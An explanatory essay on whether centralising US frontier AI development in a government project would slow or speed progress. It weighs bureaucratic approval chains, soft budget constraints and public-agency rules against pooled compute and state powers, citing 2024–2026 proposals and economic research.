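# Would bureaucracy slow frontier AI progress if a government centralised development?

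## What centralising AI development would mean

Centralising AI development would mean replacing the private companies that now compete to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, with a single project led by the government. In the United States those companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which each raise their own money, hire their own researchers and train their own models. Since 2024, advisers to Congress, researchers and political writers have proposed or weighed some version of a national project. The usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the US government built the first atomic bombs. This comparison is now so common that *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

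People who have thought about a centralised government AI project disagree about how fast it would progress. A government would bring bureaucracy, meaning the approvals, fixed rules and reporting duties that decisions must go through in a large organisation. It could also pool computing power that is now split between rival firms. Weighing these effects against each other requires knowing what kind of project it would be and what it would replace.

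### One project for all the training

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined centralisation in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that leaves open whether it would speed up or slow down US development overall. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A footnote to the copy on the discussion forum LessWrong defines centralising as either merging all existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. Either route would need substantial involvement by the US government. That involvement might amount to nationalisation, though Hadshar and Davidson think milder forms are more likely. By "western" they mostly mean American, since they assume that no plausible AGI developer exists outside the United States and China, and they count Google DeepMind as a US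 company because most of its data centres are there.

In practice, AI development is centralised if one project does all of a country's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Other companies might still have a large role. Forethought sketches one design in which the central project would do only pre-training and safety testing, and would have to share models close to its best with private firms, which would adapt them and sell access.

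Even strict regulation falls outside the definition. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills under consideration in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a fourth bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would regulate development itself by requiring labs to get a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. Any of these bills could slow a lab considerably. But a lab with a permit would still own or rent its own chips, pay its own staff and compete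 with the other labs that hold permits.

A government can also fund AI without centralising its development. Forethought names defence contracting and public-private partnerships as ways for a government to be closely involved while several developers continue their work. The Genesis Mission, for example, leaves the frontier labs as they are. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) describes it as an Energy Department-led effort to speed up research with AI.

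### Who would employ the staff and sign the contracts

A centralised project could take at least four legal forms, which differ in who hires the researchers and who buys the chips. Government rules tend to constrain hiring and purchasing most.

| Form | Who employs the staff | Who signs the contracts | Earlier US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | The federal government, as civil servants | Federal contracting officers | NASA |
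| Contractor-run project | A company or university | The government signs with the operator, and the operator signs with its suppliers | Los Alamos, which the University of California ran for the Army |
| Forced merger | One merged company, under government ownership or control | The company's own managers | Conrail, which Congress formed out of bankrupt railroads in the 1970s |
| Public-private consortium | The member companies, which lend people to a joint body, and the joint body itself | The joint body, within a budget that members and government agree | Sematech, which chipmakers and the Defense Department funded together from 1987 |

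In a state agency, a research manager who wants another ten thousand chips needs an appropriation, a law in which Congress lets the agency spend a set sum for a set purpose. The purchase then has to go through federal procurement, the government's process for buying things. In a contractor-run project, the government still owns the work and pays for it, but the contractor can set its own salaries and place many orders itself, as far as its contract allows. A merged company might buy and hire much as the labs do now, unless the law that created it attached conditions. A consortium has fewer public rules to follow, but its members have to agree on what to share with firms that were recently their rivals.

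A government could combine these forms. A new agency could own the data centres and pay one of today's labs to run them, or Congress could merge the labs and make the merged company follow a department's spending rules. Closing all but the leading lab would be a variant of the merger in which staff at the closed labs had no employer until the remaining lab hired them, and nobody could force them to accept its offer.

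### The proposals so far

The best-known official proposal came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the commission did not clearly call for centralised development, since long contracts with several companies would leave more than one of them training models.

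On 5 June 2026 President Trump said that the federal government might take direct equity stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He said the American public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies" under such an arrangement. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026), one proposal would have had OpenAI donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", while Anthropic stayed out. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have half. The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for either man's plan. By early July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report relayed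 by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42 billion at the $850 billion valuation in Stan's headline.

Critics called this nationalisation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) says in its headline that the same party "Wants To Nationalize AI Companies". That label is a poor guide to how fast AI would advance, though the complaint about political consistency may be fair. A 5% shareholder receives a share of the profits and has a small vote, but does not choose training runs or order chips. Sanders's 50% stake in every lab would give the government real influence, and it could in time push the labs to merge, but they would go on training separately until it did.

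Open calls for full public ownership came in the autumn. On 30 October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), a column for the news site Zeteo. Three days later, after readers had taken the column for a call to bail the companies out, he republished it with a new introduction as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). The introduction says that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could take over the companies using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Ackerman sees this as a question of sovereignty and is concerned with who holds the technology. The state could meet the demand for public ownership by seizing four labs and continuing to run them separately, which would not centralise development.

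By 6 December 2026, none of these proposals had created a centralised project, and the administration had settled on an agreement with the companies. When the White House presented an executive order and an industry accord on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed in early December with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal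 standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and are based on the signatories remaining separate firms.

### The labs as they work now

A government project would take over from a few companies that release new models every few months. Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to its Mythos model in spring 2026 and announced two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. That makes three new models from two companies in one month, which is too short a period to establish a rate.

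A lab's executives decide whether to start a training run. They weigh the cost, the supply of chips and the results of smaller experiments, and they don't need a federal permit to begin. The Ban Superintelligence Act would change that. The labs do have internal procedures. Google is a very large company, and the accord's commitments will add board reviews and control standards at all six signatories.

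The US government already intervenes at a later stage, when finished models are about to be released. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a framework, described as voluntary, for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before public release. That same month, to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took both models offline within days of unveiling them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Two weeks later the government allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed unavailable. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were making these decisions company by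 company, without law, process or oversight.

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was choosing which companies and entities could use the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. By October, Conner (2026) had called the system "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that the government had not published the framework. Hashim and colleagues likewise say that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect write current practice into law. A government project would therefore be compared with private labs that already wait for officials before they can sell their best models.

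### Pace and release dates

The events of June also show why release dates are a bad measure of progress. Pace here means how fast the best available AI capability improves. GPT-5.6 Sol was as capable with 20 customers as it would have been with millions, though someone who followed only public products would have recorded a halt in progress. The vetting framework that O'Brien describes applies before public release and does not affect when a company may begin training the next model.

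Delaying the release of a finished model can also affect research over time. A lab that cannot sell the model loses revenue that would have paid for chips, and it learns less about how the model fails in ordinary use. A two-week delay probably has little effect, but a year-long delay could slow research.

Release dates would be an even worse guide to progress under a centralised project. Forethought expects a single project to have much less reason to sell its best systems, because no competitor would be trying to sell better ones sooner. The public might see a new model once every two years while the project's own staff worked with a far more capable one. Outsiders would call that a slowdown, even though progress inside the project might not have slowed. A better measure is when the project's best internal model reaches a given level of ability, although secrecy might well hide that date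 from the public.

### Slower than what?

Whether centralising slows progress depends on when private labs would have reached the same capability without it. Suppose a national project reaches some level of capability 30 months after it starts. If private labs would have taken 24 months, centralising has delayed that capability by six months. If they would have taken 36, it has brought it forward by six. Once the government has centralised development, the private labs' date can only be estimated, and most of the disagreement about speed is about how to estimate it.

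A state project can hardly slow down work that nobody else is doing, so the effect of centralisation depends on what it replaces. The Manhattan Project is an example. In the discussion under *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, John Wentworth, who expects centralisation to slow AI down massively, said that government control had not slowed the US nuclear programme. As he understood it, there were "basically zero Western groups and zero dollars" working towards a bomb beforehand, so the alternative was no project at all. That is slightly too strong, since Britain had begun its own bomb research by 1941. But no private firms were racing to build a bomb, which is what matters for a comparison with AI.

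Frontier AI already has several well-funded developers. Because the pace of progress is measured by the best model available, a national project has to move faster than whichever developer would otherwise have led. If it were faster than only the average lab, the country would still be behind where it might have been. The leading lab's speed also changes as its computing power grows.

The number of labs could also fall without any government decision. Training runs are getting more expensive, which favours fewer developers, though Forethought doubts that only one would remain. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Antitrust law also makes a monopoly less likely.

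AI labs choose their own training runs in 2026, but by 2028 the law might limit that choice. Under the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a federal body called CAISI could require companies to keep within set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. A national project that was slower than today's labs might be faster than labs under such limits. Whether centralisation would slow AI down therefore depends on which labs the project is compared with and what rules those labs face.

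## The case that a government project would be slower

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), commented under Davidson and Hadshar's essay that centralisation "would likely massively slow down capabilities progress", and that they had missed the most important consideration. He didn't explain why centralisation would have this effect, but he gave fusion research as an example of a field that slowed after it centralised. Others in the thread disputed his account of fusion's history.

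Davidson and Hadshar expected one project to be more bureaucratic than several and perhaps less inventive. They also thought it might provoke China into trying to hold the United States back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. They weighed these possible causes of delay against the gain from pooling computing power.

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the fullest recent argument that nationalisation would slow AI progress. It was published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. Thierer describes a market as a process of discovery in which firms try rival ideas, and customers and investors drop the ones that fail. Under nationalisation, he argues, officials would use review procedures, licences and compliance mandates to choose which technical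 approaches to develop. He expects new approaches to suffer because bureaucracies "excel at preserving existing structures and procedures".

Thierer's historical examples come mainly from airlines and communications, where regulators kept new competitors out. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who took over the Civil Aeronautics Board in the late 1970s, concluded that the airlines had captured it beyond repair, and helped abolish it. These cases are good evidence that officials can shelter existing firms for decades, but much weaker evidence about how fast a state laboratory does research.

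Wentworth and Thierer both say more about the result than about what would cause it. Economists and political scientists had explained several of the mechanisms decades earlier, mostly to show why planned economies fell behind and why American public agencies behave as they do.

### One management against the best of several

Another commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay argued that a single project would probably be run less well than the best of several competing companies. The commenter thought an AI project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire and promote, how to debug a training run, which internal tools to build, and how teams pass on what they have learned. Even coding standards and the way people hold meetings could together make a large difference. A badly run organisation with ten times the budget might therefore get less done than a well-run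 one.

The core of the argument is that the fastest of several labs will, on average, be faster than a single project chosen at random. Suppose that, with equal computing power, a lab's speed ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 times the average depending on the quality of its management, with every value equally likely. A single project's expected speed would be the average, while the fastest of four independent labs would be expected to run at 1.3 times that speed. Since the pace of progress depends on the best model available, the single project would need a 30% gain from somewhere else to match the four labs.

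A government would not have to choose at random. It could close every lab but the leader and keep the leader's managers, so that the project started out as well run as the best of the four. But later mistakes would do more harm. Today, if the leading lab appoints a poor head of research, another lab overtakes it within months and the frontier keeps moving. A sole project that made the same mistake would hold back the whole country until somebody corrected it.

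The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz reached a similar result formally in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986). They found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more concentrated. The judgement of the person at the top then shapes so many other appointments that a very capable leader does great good and a poor one does great harm. Centralisation could therefore produce a faster project than any of today's labs for a few years and a slower one afterwards.

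The commenter added that AI does not need the government's money, because capital markets can pay. *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), an article in Foreign Affairs, likewise says that investors now fund AI on a scale that would once have required a government. One of the essay's two authors tentatively agreed with the commenter that full consolidation was more likely to slow AI down than speed it up. However, this author could imagine taking the opposite view if the central project had much more computing power.

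### Approvals in a row

Bureaucracy slows an organisation most obviously by requiring several people to approve a project before it can go ahead. This delays projects and means that some good ones are turned down. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, observed that people who judge projects reject some good ones and accept some bad ones, and compared two ways of arranging the judges. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In what they called a polyarchy, separate decision makers can each approve a project on their own, so an idea that one rejects may still be approved by another.

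Suppose two reviewers judge ideas independently, and each approves a good idea with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If both must approve, a good idea gets through 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If approval from either is enough, a good idea fails only when both reject it, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

| Arrangement | Good ideas that go ahead | Bad ideas that go ahead |
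|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 64% | 4% |
| Five reviewers, all must approve | 33% | 0.03% |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 96% | 36% |

A second required approval stops most of the bad ideas that pass the first. Few bad ideas remain after that, so further approvals mostly block good ones. Going from two required approvals to five lowers the share of bad ideas that pass by about four percentage points and the share of good ideas that pass by 31.

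Whether the stricter arrangement is worse depends on how much time and computing power ideas take to test, and how many of them are good. Suppose ten out of 100 proposals are good. If both reviewers must approve, the organisation runs ten projects, about six of them good. If either can approve, it runs 42, nearly ten of them good. The second rule produces three more successes and 29 more failures, so it is better only if a success gains more than nine times what a failure loses. The gain could easily be that large for a small experiment that ties up a few chips for a day, but it may not be for a training run that occupies a whole data centre for months. A private lab would also want several people to agree before it started a run that large.

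Waiting for approvals also slows progress, because each AI experiment tends to depend on the results of the last. Suppose an experiment takes two weeks and each approval takes another two. A team that needs one approval per experiment can get through 13 rounds in a year, while a team that needs five in a row can get through only four. Reviewers in a technical field are often researchers themselves, so reviews also take time away from experiments. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, count the time spent on decisions as one of the drawbacks of committees.

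A sensible director would give each team a share of the computing power to spend as it likes, which is the usual way to avoid sending every small experiment through five offices. This would restore much of the independence that separate labs provide, so the argument holds only if a government project would be less willing than a company to delegate. The labs are also somewhat less independent than the argument assumes. Researchers at different companies read the same papers and move between employers, and an idea they all think hopeless has little more chance with four labs than with one.

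Opponents of government control sometimes cite the first aeroplane. Samuel Langley's publicly funded machine crashed in December 1903, and nine days later the Wright brothers flew after spending about $2,000, or roughly $70,000 in today's money. An opinion piece in The Hill uses the case to argue that government control would probably slow AI down. One failed machine is weak evidence that public projects in general are slow. The story better illustrates the second chance in the table, because the country had a working aeroplane nine days after Langley's failure only because nobody had stopped the Wright brothers from trying something else.

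### Checking beforehand because stopping is hard

Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu proposed that a state insists on so many reviews because it cannot make itself cut off money later. In *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (1998), they compare two ways to weed out bad research projects. An investor can let many start and close the ones that disappoint, or examine proposals closely and let only a few begin. The first way requires a believable threat of closure. Nobody believes that threat when an organisation has a soft budget constraint, meaning that it can expect more money after overspending.

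*Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) lays out the model stage by stage. In an example with invented figures, a research stage costs $1 million, a development stage costs $4 million, and a finished project brings in $7 million on average. Some projects finish after these two stages, for a gain of $2 million. Others need a further $4 million, which brings their total cost to $9 million and makes them a loss of $2 million. Neither the funder nor the team knows which kind a project is before the research stage.

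By the end of the research stage, the team knows whether its project is costly, but the funder doesn't. If a team with a costly project admitted this and stopped, only $1 million would be wasted. But the team gains reputation from a finished project and nothing from an abandoned one, and it can expect the funder to keep paying. Once the funder has spent $5 million, another $4 million will bring in $7 million, so finishing will look better than quitting, and a funder with enough money will pay. The team therefore keeps quiet. If half of all projects are costly, the funder only breaks even overall.

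If there are several independent investors instead, a team that overspends has to persuade a new one, who cannot see how closely the first investor supervised the work and will want a share of the return. The first investor then has less reason to supervise closely, which makes a rescue less profitable, so it often doesn't happen. Teams foresee this and give up costly projects early. In the example, the investors then lose $1 million on each bad project and gain $2 million on each good one, for an average gain of half a million dollars per project.

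The state knows it will not stop projects later, so it examines them closely at the start. In this model, the bureaucracy is a rational response to soft funding, and firing the bureaucrats would only let more bad projects through. But the examination takes time, and the examiners reject some promising work. The earlier version of the paper, *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies* (1992), describes this dilemma as "too-early-to know" and "too-late-to stop". Qian and Xu also find that a centralised economy may run fewer parallel projects, which lowers the odds that any succeeds.

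Under their theory, advance screening should work tolerably where the examiners already understand the science, and badly where they don't. Qian and Xu argue that this is why centralised economies kept up in nuclear technology and aerospace but did so poorly in computers. The physics of rockets was already well understood, whereas computer science was in its infancy when the Soviet Union began building computers. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, draws the same contrast between Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's centrally run electronics city, and Silicon Valley. He thinks central planning suits a country catching up along a known path but fails when the country has to explore. The Soviet economy differed from the American one in many other ways, though, so we can't isolate the effect of funding by looking at how its computer industry fared.

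Frontier AI development includes both predictable and unpredictable work. Developers can use small training runs to predict fairly well how a larger run of the same kind will perform, so a committee reviewing a big pre-training run would have reliable figures. But nobody can say in advance which new training method will work, and a first test is often cheap. Qian and Xu find that soft budgets do the most damage under these two conditions, when little is known beforehand and starting a project costs little. A state project might therefore keep pace in the size of its training runs but fall behind in finding new methods. That would eventually slow the large runs too, since they use methods discovered in earlier small experiments.

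American governments find it hard to let failing operations close. The R Street Institute essay reports that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Maskin and Xu note that a funder who cares about jobs as well as profit has even more reason to keep a failing project going. If a national AI project's data centres employed people in a dozen states, those states' representatives would defend the centres. Closing the whole project would be harder still, because the country would have no other.

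However, a shortage of chips might supply much of the discipline that competing investors supply now, at least inside the project and for as long as the shortage lasted. Maskin and Xu describe work by Erik Berglöf and Gérard Roland, who showed that a funder will drop a bad project, even one worth finishing, if it has something better to do with the money. An AI project with more good ideas than chips would regularly be in that position. A team that wanted to continue a disappointing run would be taking chips from colleagues, who would object.

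### What public managers cannot decide

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the usual complaints about lazy officials and red tape explained very little. In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989), he compared an office in Watertown, Massachusetts, that issued driving licences with a nearby McDonald's. The licence office had long queues and harried clerks, while the restaurant was quick and friendly. Yet McDonald's had far more rules, with a 600-page manual that set the thickness of the chips and the order for flipping burgers. Its workers were also younger and worse paid.

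Wilson traced the difference to three constraints that bind public agencies much more tightly than firms. An agency cannot keep what it earns or saves for the benefit of its members, its managers cannot hire, buy and build as they judge best, and it has to pursue goals that others have chosen for it. Legislatures, courts, politicians and interest groups hold much of the power over all three, so a public manager who wants to survive attends to them first. Wilson wrote that government managers focus on these constraints, which he called the "top line", while business managers focus on the bottom line.

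A federal agency answers to five outside bodies on staffing alone. Congress decides how many people it may employ and what to pay them. The Office of Personnel Management sets the rules for selecting them, and the Office of Management and Budget decides how many there may be at each rank. The Merit Systems Protection Board sets the rules for demoting or dismissing them, and the courts decide whether the agency has obeyed the other four. Of these constraints, opponents of nationalising AI, including the economist Tyler Cowen, mention pay most often. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises his argument.

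Suppose a new kind of chip would double the speed of an AI developer's experiments. A company's chief executive could cancel a building, borrow money and order the chips that week from a trusted supplier. The director of a state AI agency would have only that year's appropriation, which Congress may have divided between salaries, buildings and equipment. Wilson describes agencies that had to advertise for bids and usually take the lowest, and that could not simply return to a supplier who had served them well. Some purchasing rules have loosened since 1989, but a director still has to follow rules set by others.

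The third constraint would grow with the project's importance. Congress might simultaneously want data centres spread across many states, a share of contracts for small businesses, strict secrecy and regular reports. Each demand could be reasonable, but each would give someone outside the project grounds to delay a decision. According to a reader's summary on Goodreads, Wilson wrote that such side goals leave agencies with more managers than private organisations doing similar work, make those managers take fewer risks, and push decisions up towards the top. That would bring back the long series of approvals, this time for political reasons.

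Money alone would be unlikely to solve this. The licence office was short of money, and the agency lost 400 workers, about a quarter of its staff, in 1981 while its workload was rising. A national AI project would presumably begin with a large budget and so avoid that cause of delay. But it would still have to satisfy the same five bodies, which usually pay more attention to well-funded agencies.

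Wilson relies on close description and comparison, and does not measure how much delay the constraints cause. An office that issues licences is also very different from a research laboratory, and he warned that public agencies differ in the problems they face. Still, his account gives good reason to expect delay from a state agency that operates under ordinary federal rules. He says that most of these rules come from the legislature, and that agencies often dislike them as much as the public does. In principle, Congress could let the Defense Department follow the same rules as IBM, but he thought democratic politics would prevent this in practice.

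### Blame for accidents and none for delay

Officials have to answer in public when something they approved goes wrong, but usually not when they hold something up for two months, because nobody can point to what would have happened in that time. Wilson's example, as Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration* recounts, is the Food and Drug Administration, which hesitates over new drugs because the public would blame it if one later proved harmful. Patients injured by an unsafe drug can testify before Congress, but most of those who would have recovered with a drug still under review never learn that it would have helped them.

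The same imbalance could lengthen every safety and security check in a state AI project. Suppose an extra month of review lowers the chance of an embarrassing failure from 2% to 1%. An official who would share the blame for a failure but lose nothing from a delay will order the review. A further month might lower the chance from 1% to 0.5%, and the official will want that one too. A company executive making the same decision also loses a month's revenue each time, and so at some point stops adding months. The official's extra months might be worth having, given what a frontier model could do in the wrong hands, but they would still slow the project.

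Public managers gain little from working faster. Wilson imagines a new head of the Watertown licensing office who shortens the queues. Drivers then start coming from Boston, and the queues grow back. The legislature sees no reason to spend more on Watertown when the Boston office is now empty, and drivers cannot take their business to a competitor because only the state issues licences. A McDonald's manager who serves people faster, by contrast, sells more hamburgers.

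A centralised project would have a monopoly within its own country, so delay would be hard to see. In 2026, anyone can tell that a lab is behind when another lab has already announced a better model. If the only project worked in secret, a president might not know whether a result that took three years could have taken two.

If a government centralised AI to stay ahead of China, its officials might be less cautious, because they could fear blame for falling behind as much as blame for accidents. How much they feared it would depend on what they knew about Chinese progress. If Chinese models were clearly a year behind, or if nobody could tell how close they were, caution would still be safer for an official's career.

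### Large companies are bureaucratic too

Google has well over a hundred thousand employees, and its researchers also fill in forms and wait for signatures. The arithmetic of required approvals is the same whoever employs the reviewers. Companies can have soft budgets too. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Haizhou Huang and Chenggang Xu in which a firm that pays for its own uncertain research struggles to stop it, for much the same reason that a state does. The firm would do better to bring in several outside investors who each know different things. On that reasoning, an AI division funded by its parent company's profits has a softer budget than a start-up that must raise new money every year. Market economies also have public rescues, such as the American savings and loan bailout.

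Still, a company's managers can change their own rules. If a review board at Google wastes more time than it saves, the chief executive can abolish it. McDonald's has its 600 pages of rules because someone there believed they would help sell hamburgers, and it can drop any that don't. A public manager who finds a rule useless has to persuade the legislature, where someone probably wanted the rule for a reason unrelated to the agency's work. This difference comes from public control, so it would remain even if a state lab were one of several competitors.

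Companies also have rivals. A lab that lets its procedures pile up loses researchers, customers and eventually investors to one that doesn't. This limits the damage from its bureaucracy, and the country's best model comes from whichever lab has kept its procedures in check. Centralising development removes that competition, even if the government doesn't run the project. If the government let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merge into one private monopoly and then left it alone, the merged company would be free of federal hiring rules but would have no rival to take its researchers and customers if it became slow.

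A centralised project under ordinary public rules would combine both problems, which is the strongest reason to expect it to be slower than the labs. Some opponents make a broader claim. NetChoice's *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* argues that even government equity stakes in AI labs would bring progress to a "screeching halt". NetChoice is a trade association for technology companies, which have an obvious interest in the question. Ordinary minority shares would bring neither public rules nor a monopoly. A stake with special powers, like the one in U.S. Steel, could let the government block particular decisions and might do some harm, but the lab would still have to keep up with the others.

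### Slowness as a reason to centralise

Davidson took Wentworth to be arguing that a slow government project would be a good thing, although most people who expect one to be slow count that against it. If progress in AI capabilities slowed down massively, there would be more time to solve the alignment problem before very powerful systems existed, which would count heavily in favour of centralising. Davidson admitted that the essay had treated bureaucracy only as something that might shrink the American lead over China. He called Wentworth's position reasonable but did not share it. He replied that bureaucracy slows everything down indiscriminately and makes people less competent at their work, whereas reducing the risks from AI will take competent people who set the right priorities.

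The effect of bureaucracy on safety depends on whether it slows all work or only capabilities. Suppose that a dangerous level of capability is four years away and the safety research it calls for will take five, so that safety arrives a year late. If bureaucracy makes all work take half as long again, the capability arrives in six years and the safety research in seven and a half, which makes safety a year and a half late. If it slows only capabilities by the same proportion, the safety research is ready a year early.

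Wentworth's side can reply that some of the useful work would happen outside the project. University researchers, independent groups and legislators would work at their usual speed and have two more years to do it. How much they could do in that time would depend on whether a secretive project let them study its models. But China would also gain those two years. Davidson and Hadshar argue that a large lead over China would allow the United States to pause at the most dangerous stage, when AI is passing from human level to far beyond it. A project that had lost its lead to bureaucratic delays might reach that stage with no time to pause.

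## The case that a government project would be faster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, made the best-known case for a government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He writes that he would almost never want government heavily involved in technology. But he expects AI to decide the military balance within a few years, and he thinks a startup cannot run the country's most important defence project. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

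Most of Aschenbrenner's reasons for a government project concern control. He thinks a private company probably could not stop Chinese spies from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, without help from the intelligence agencies. He also thinks that no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that competing labs might rush past warning signs. None of this would make research faster, and some of it would slow research down. He wants extreme vetting, constant monitoring and work in sealed government rooms, and he wants the country to be able to use up part of its lead on safety.

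He thinks a government project would be faster because it could bring the best scientists and every available chip into one effort, and put the economy on a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions more chips. He expects the government to respond to AI as it did to Covid, late and clumsily at first and then with enormous force. Officials played down Covid until March 2020, and Congress then appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks.

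Starting a government project late would delay progress little if the private labs kept working at full speed until then. Merging the labs is a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. He says the government would need a couple of years to prepare its officials, secure the work and build a functioning merged lab. If the government waited until AI was close to automating AI research, it would be reorganising the labs just when each month of research mattered most.

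### How his forecasts have done

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checks the essay's predictions against events up to May 2026. The technical predictions did well. Aschenbrenner foresaw that models would improve by spending longer on each problem, and that electricity would limit American data centres more than chips would. He also expected models to master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, within a generation or two. The best score has since risen from about 60% to 94%.

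His political forecasts have mostly failed so far. The labs have not merged, Congress has not appropriated trillions, and democracies have not formed a coalition to build AI. The US government has loosened chip export controls, which he expected it to tighten. His deadline for the merger runs to 2028, so he could still be right about that. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to the essay, finds his technical premises believable but disputes that they make a government takeover inevitable.

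Private money has also weakened the argument that only Congress could pay. Aschenbrenner himself expected big technology companies to invest hundreds of billions of dollars each, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Stargate, a private data-centre venture involving OpenAI and SoftBank, announced a plan to invest $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. That is more than the annual cost of either the Manhattan Project or Apollo, which Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, estimate at about 0.4% of GDP each, or $100 billion today. Congress could still spend far more, since a programme as large as the 2020 Covid response would cost about 25 times as much as a year of Apollo.

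### The commission's race with China

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission based its call for a Manhattan-style programme on rivalry with China. Its 2024 report described the two countries as "neck and neck", with the lead varying between critical technologies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued for haste on historical grounds, telling Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, as quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

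If he is right, even a short lead in AI could be valuable, and the government should use whatever tools would lengthen it. The commission's *Recommendations* proposes multiyear contracts, which would give AI companies some protection from the yearly budget cycle. It also asks for a "DX rating", the highest priority the Pentagon can give an order, so that manufacturers would fill orders for AI equipment before almost all others.

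Chessen and Martell object that a race modelled on the Manhattan Project would play to China's strengths, because developing AI takes huge investments in power stations and data centres, and China is good at building on that scale. They say China is adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. They would prefer an open programme like Apollo, which would pay for new power plants and for technical approaches that companies neglect. They think trying to restrict knowledge about AGI would probably fail and would stifle American progress.

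### Powers that only a state has

The government's legal powers are a better argument for a government project than its money, because no company can order a supplier to serve it first or overrule a city's voters. Several of these powers come from the Defense Production Act.

| What the government would do | Legal power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Get chips and grid equipment first | Priority orders under Title I of the Defense Production Act | Moves the project up the queue without adding supply |
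| Pay for new factories | Purchases and subsidies under Title III of the Act | Above $50 million, normally needs an act of Congress |
| Build on federal land | Permits from the agency that manages the land | Environmental review |
| Override local bans elsewhere | A new federal law, or state laws that overrule cities | Data centres are unpopular with voters |
| Share secrets among rival labs | Voluntary agreements under Title VII of the Act | Labs can decline |
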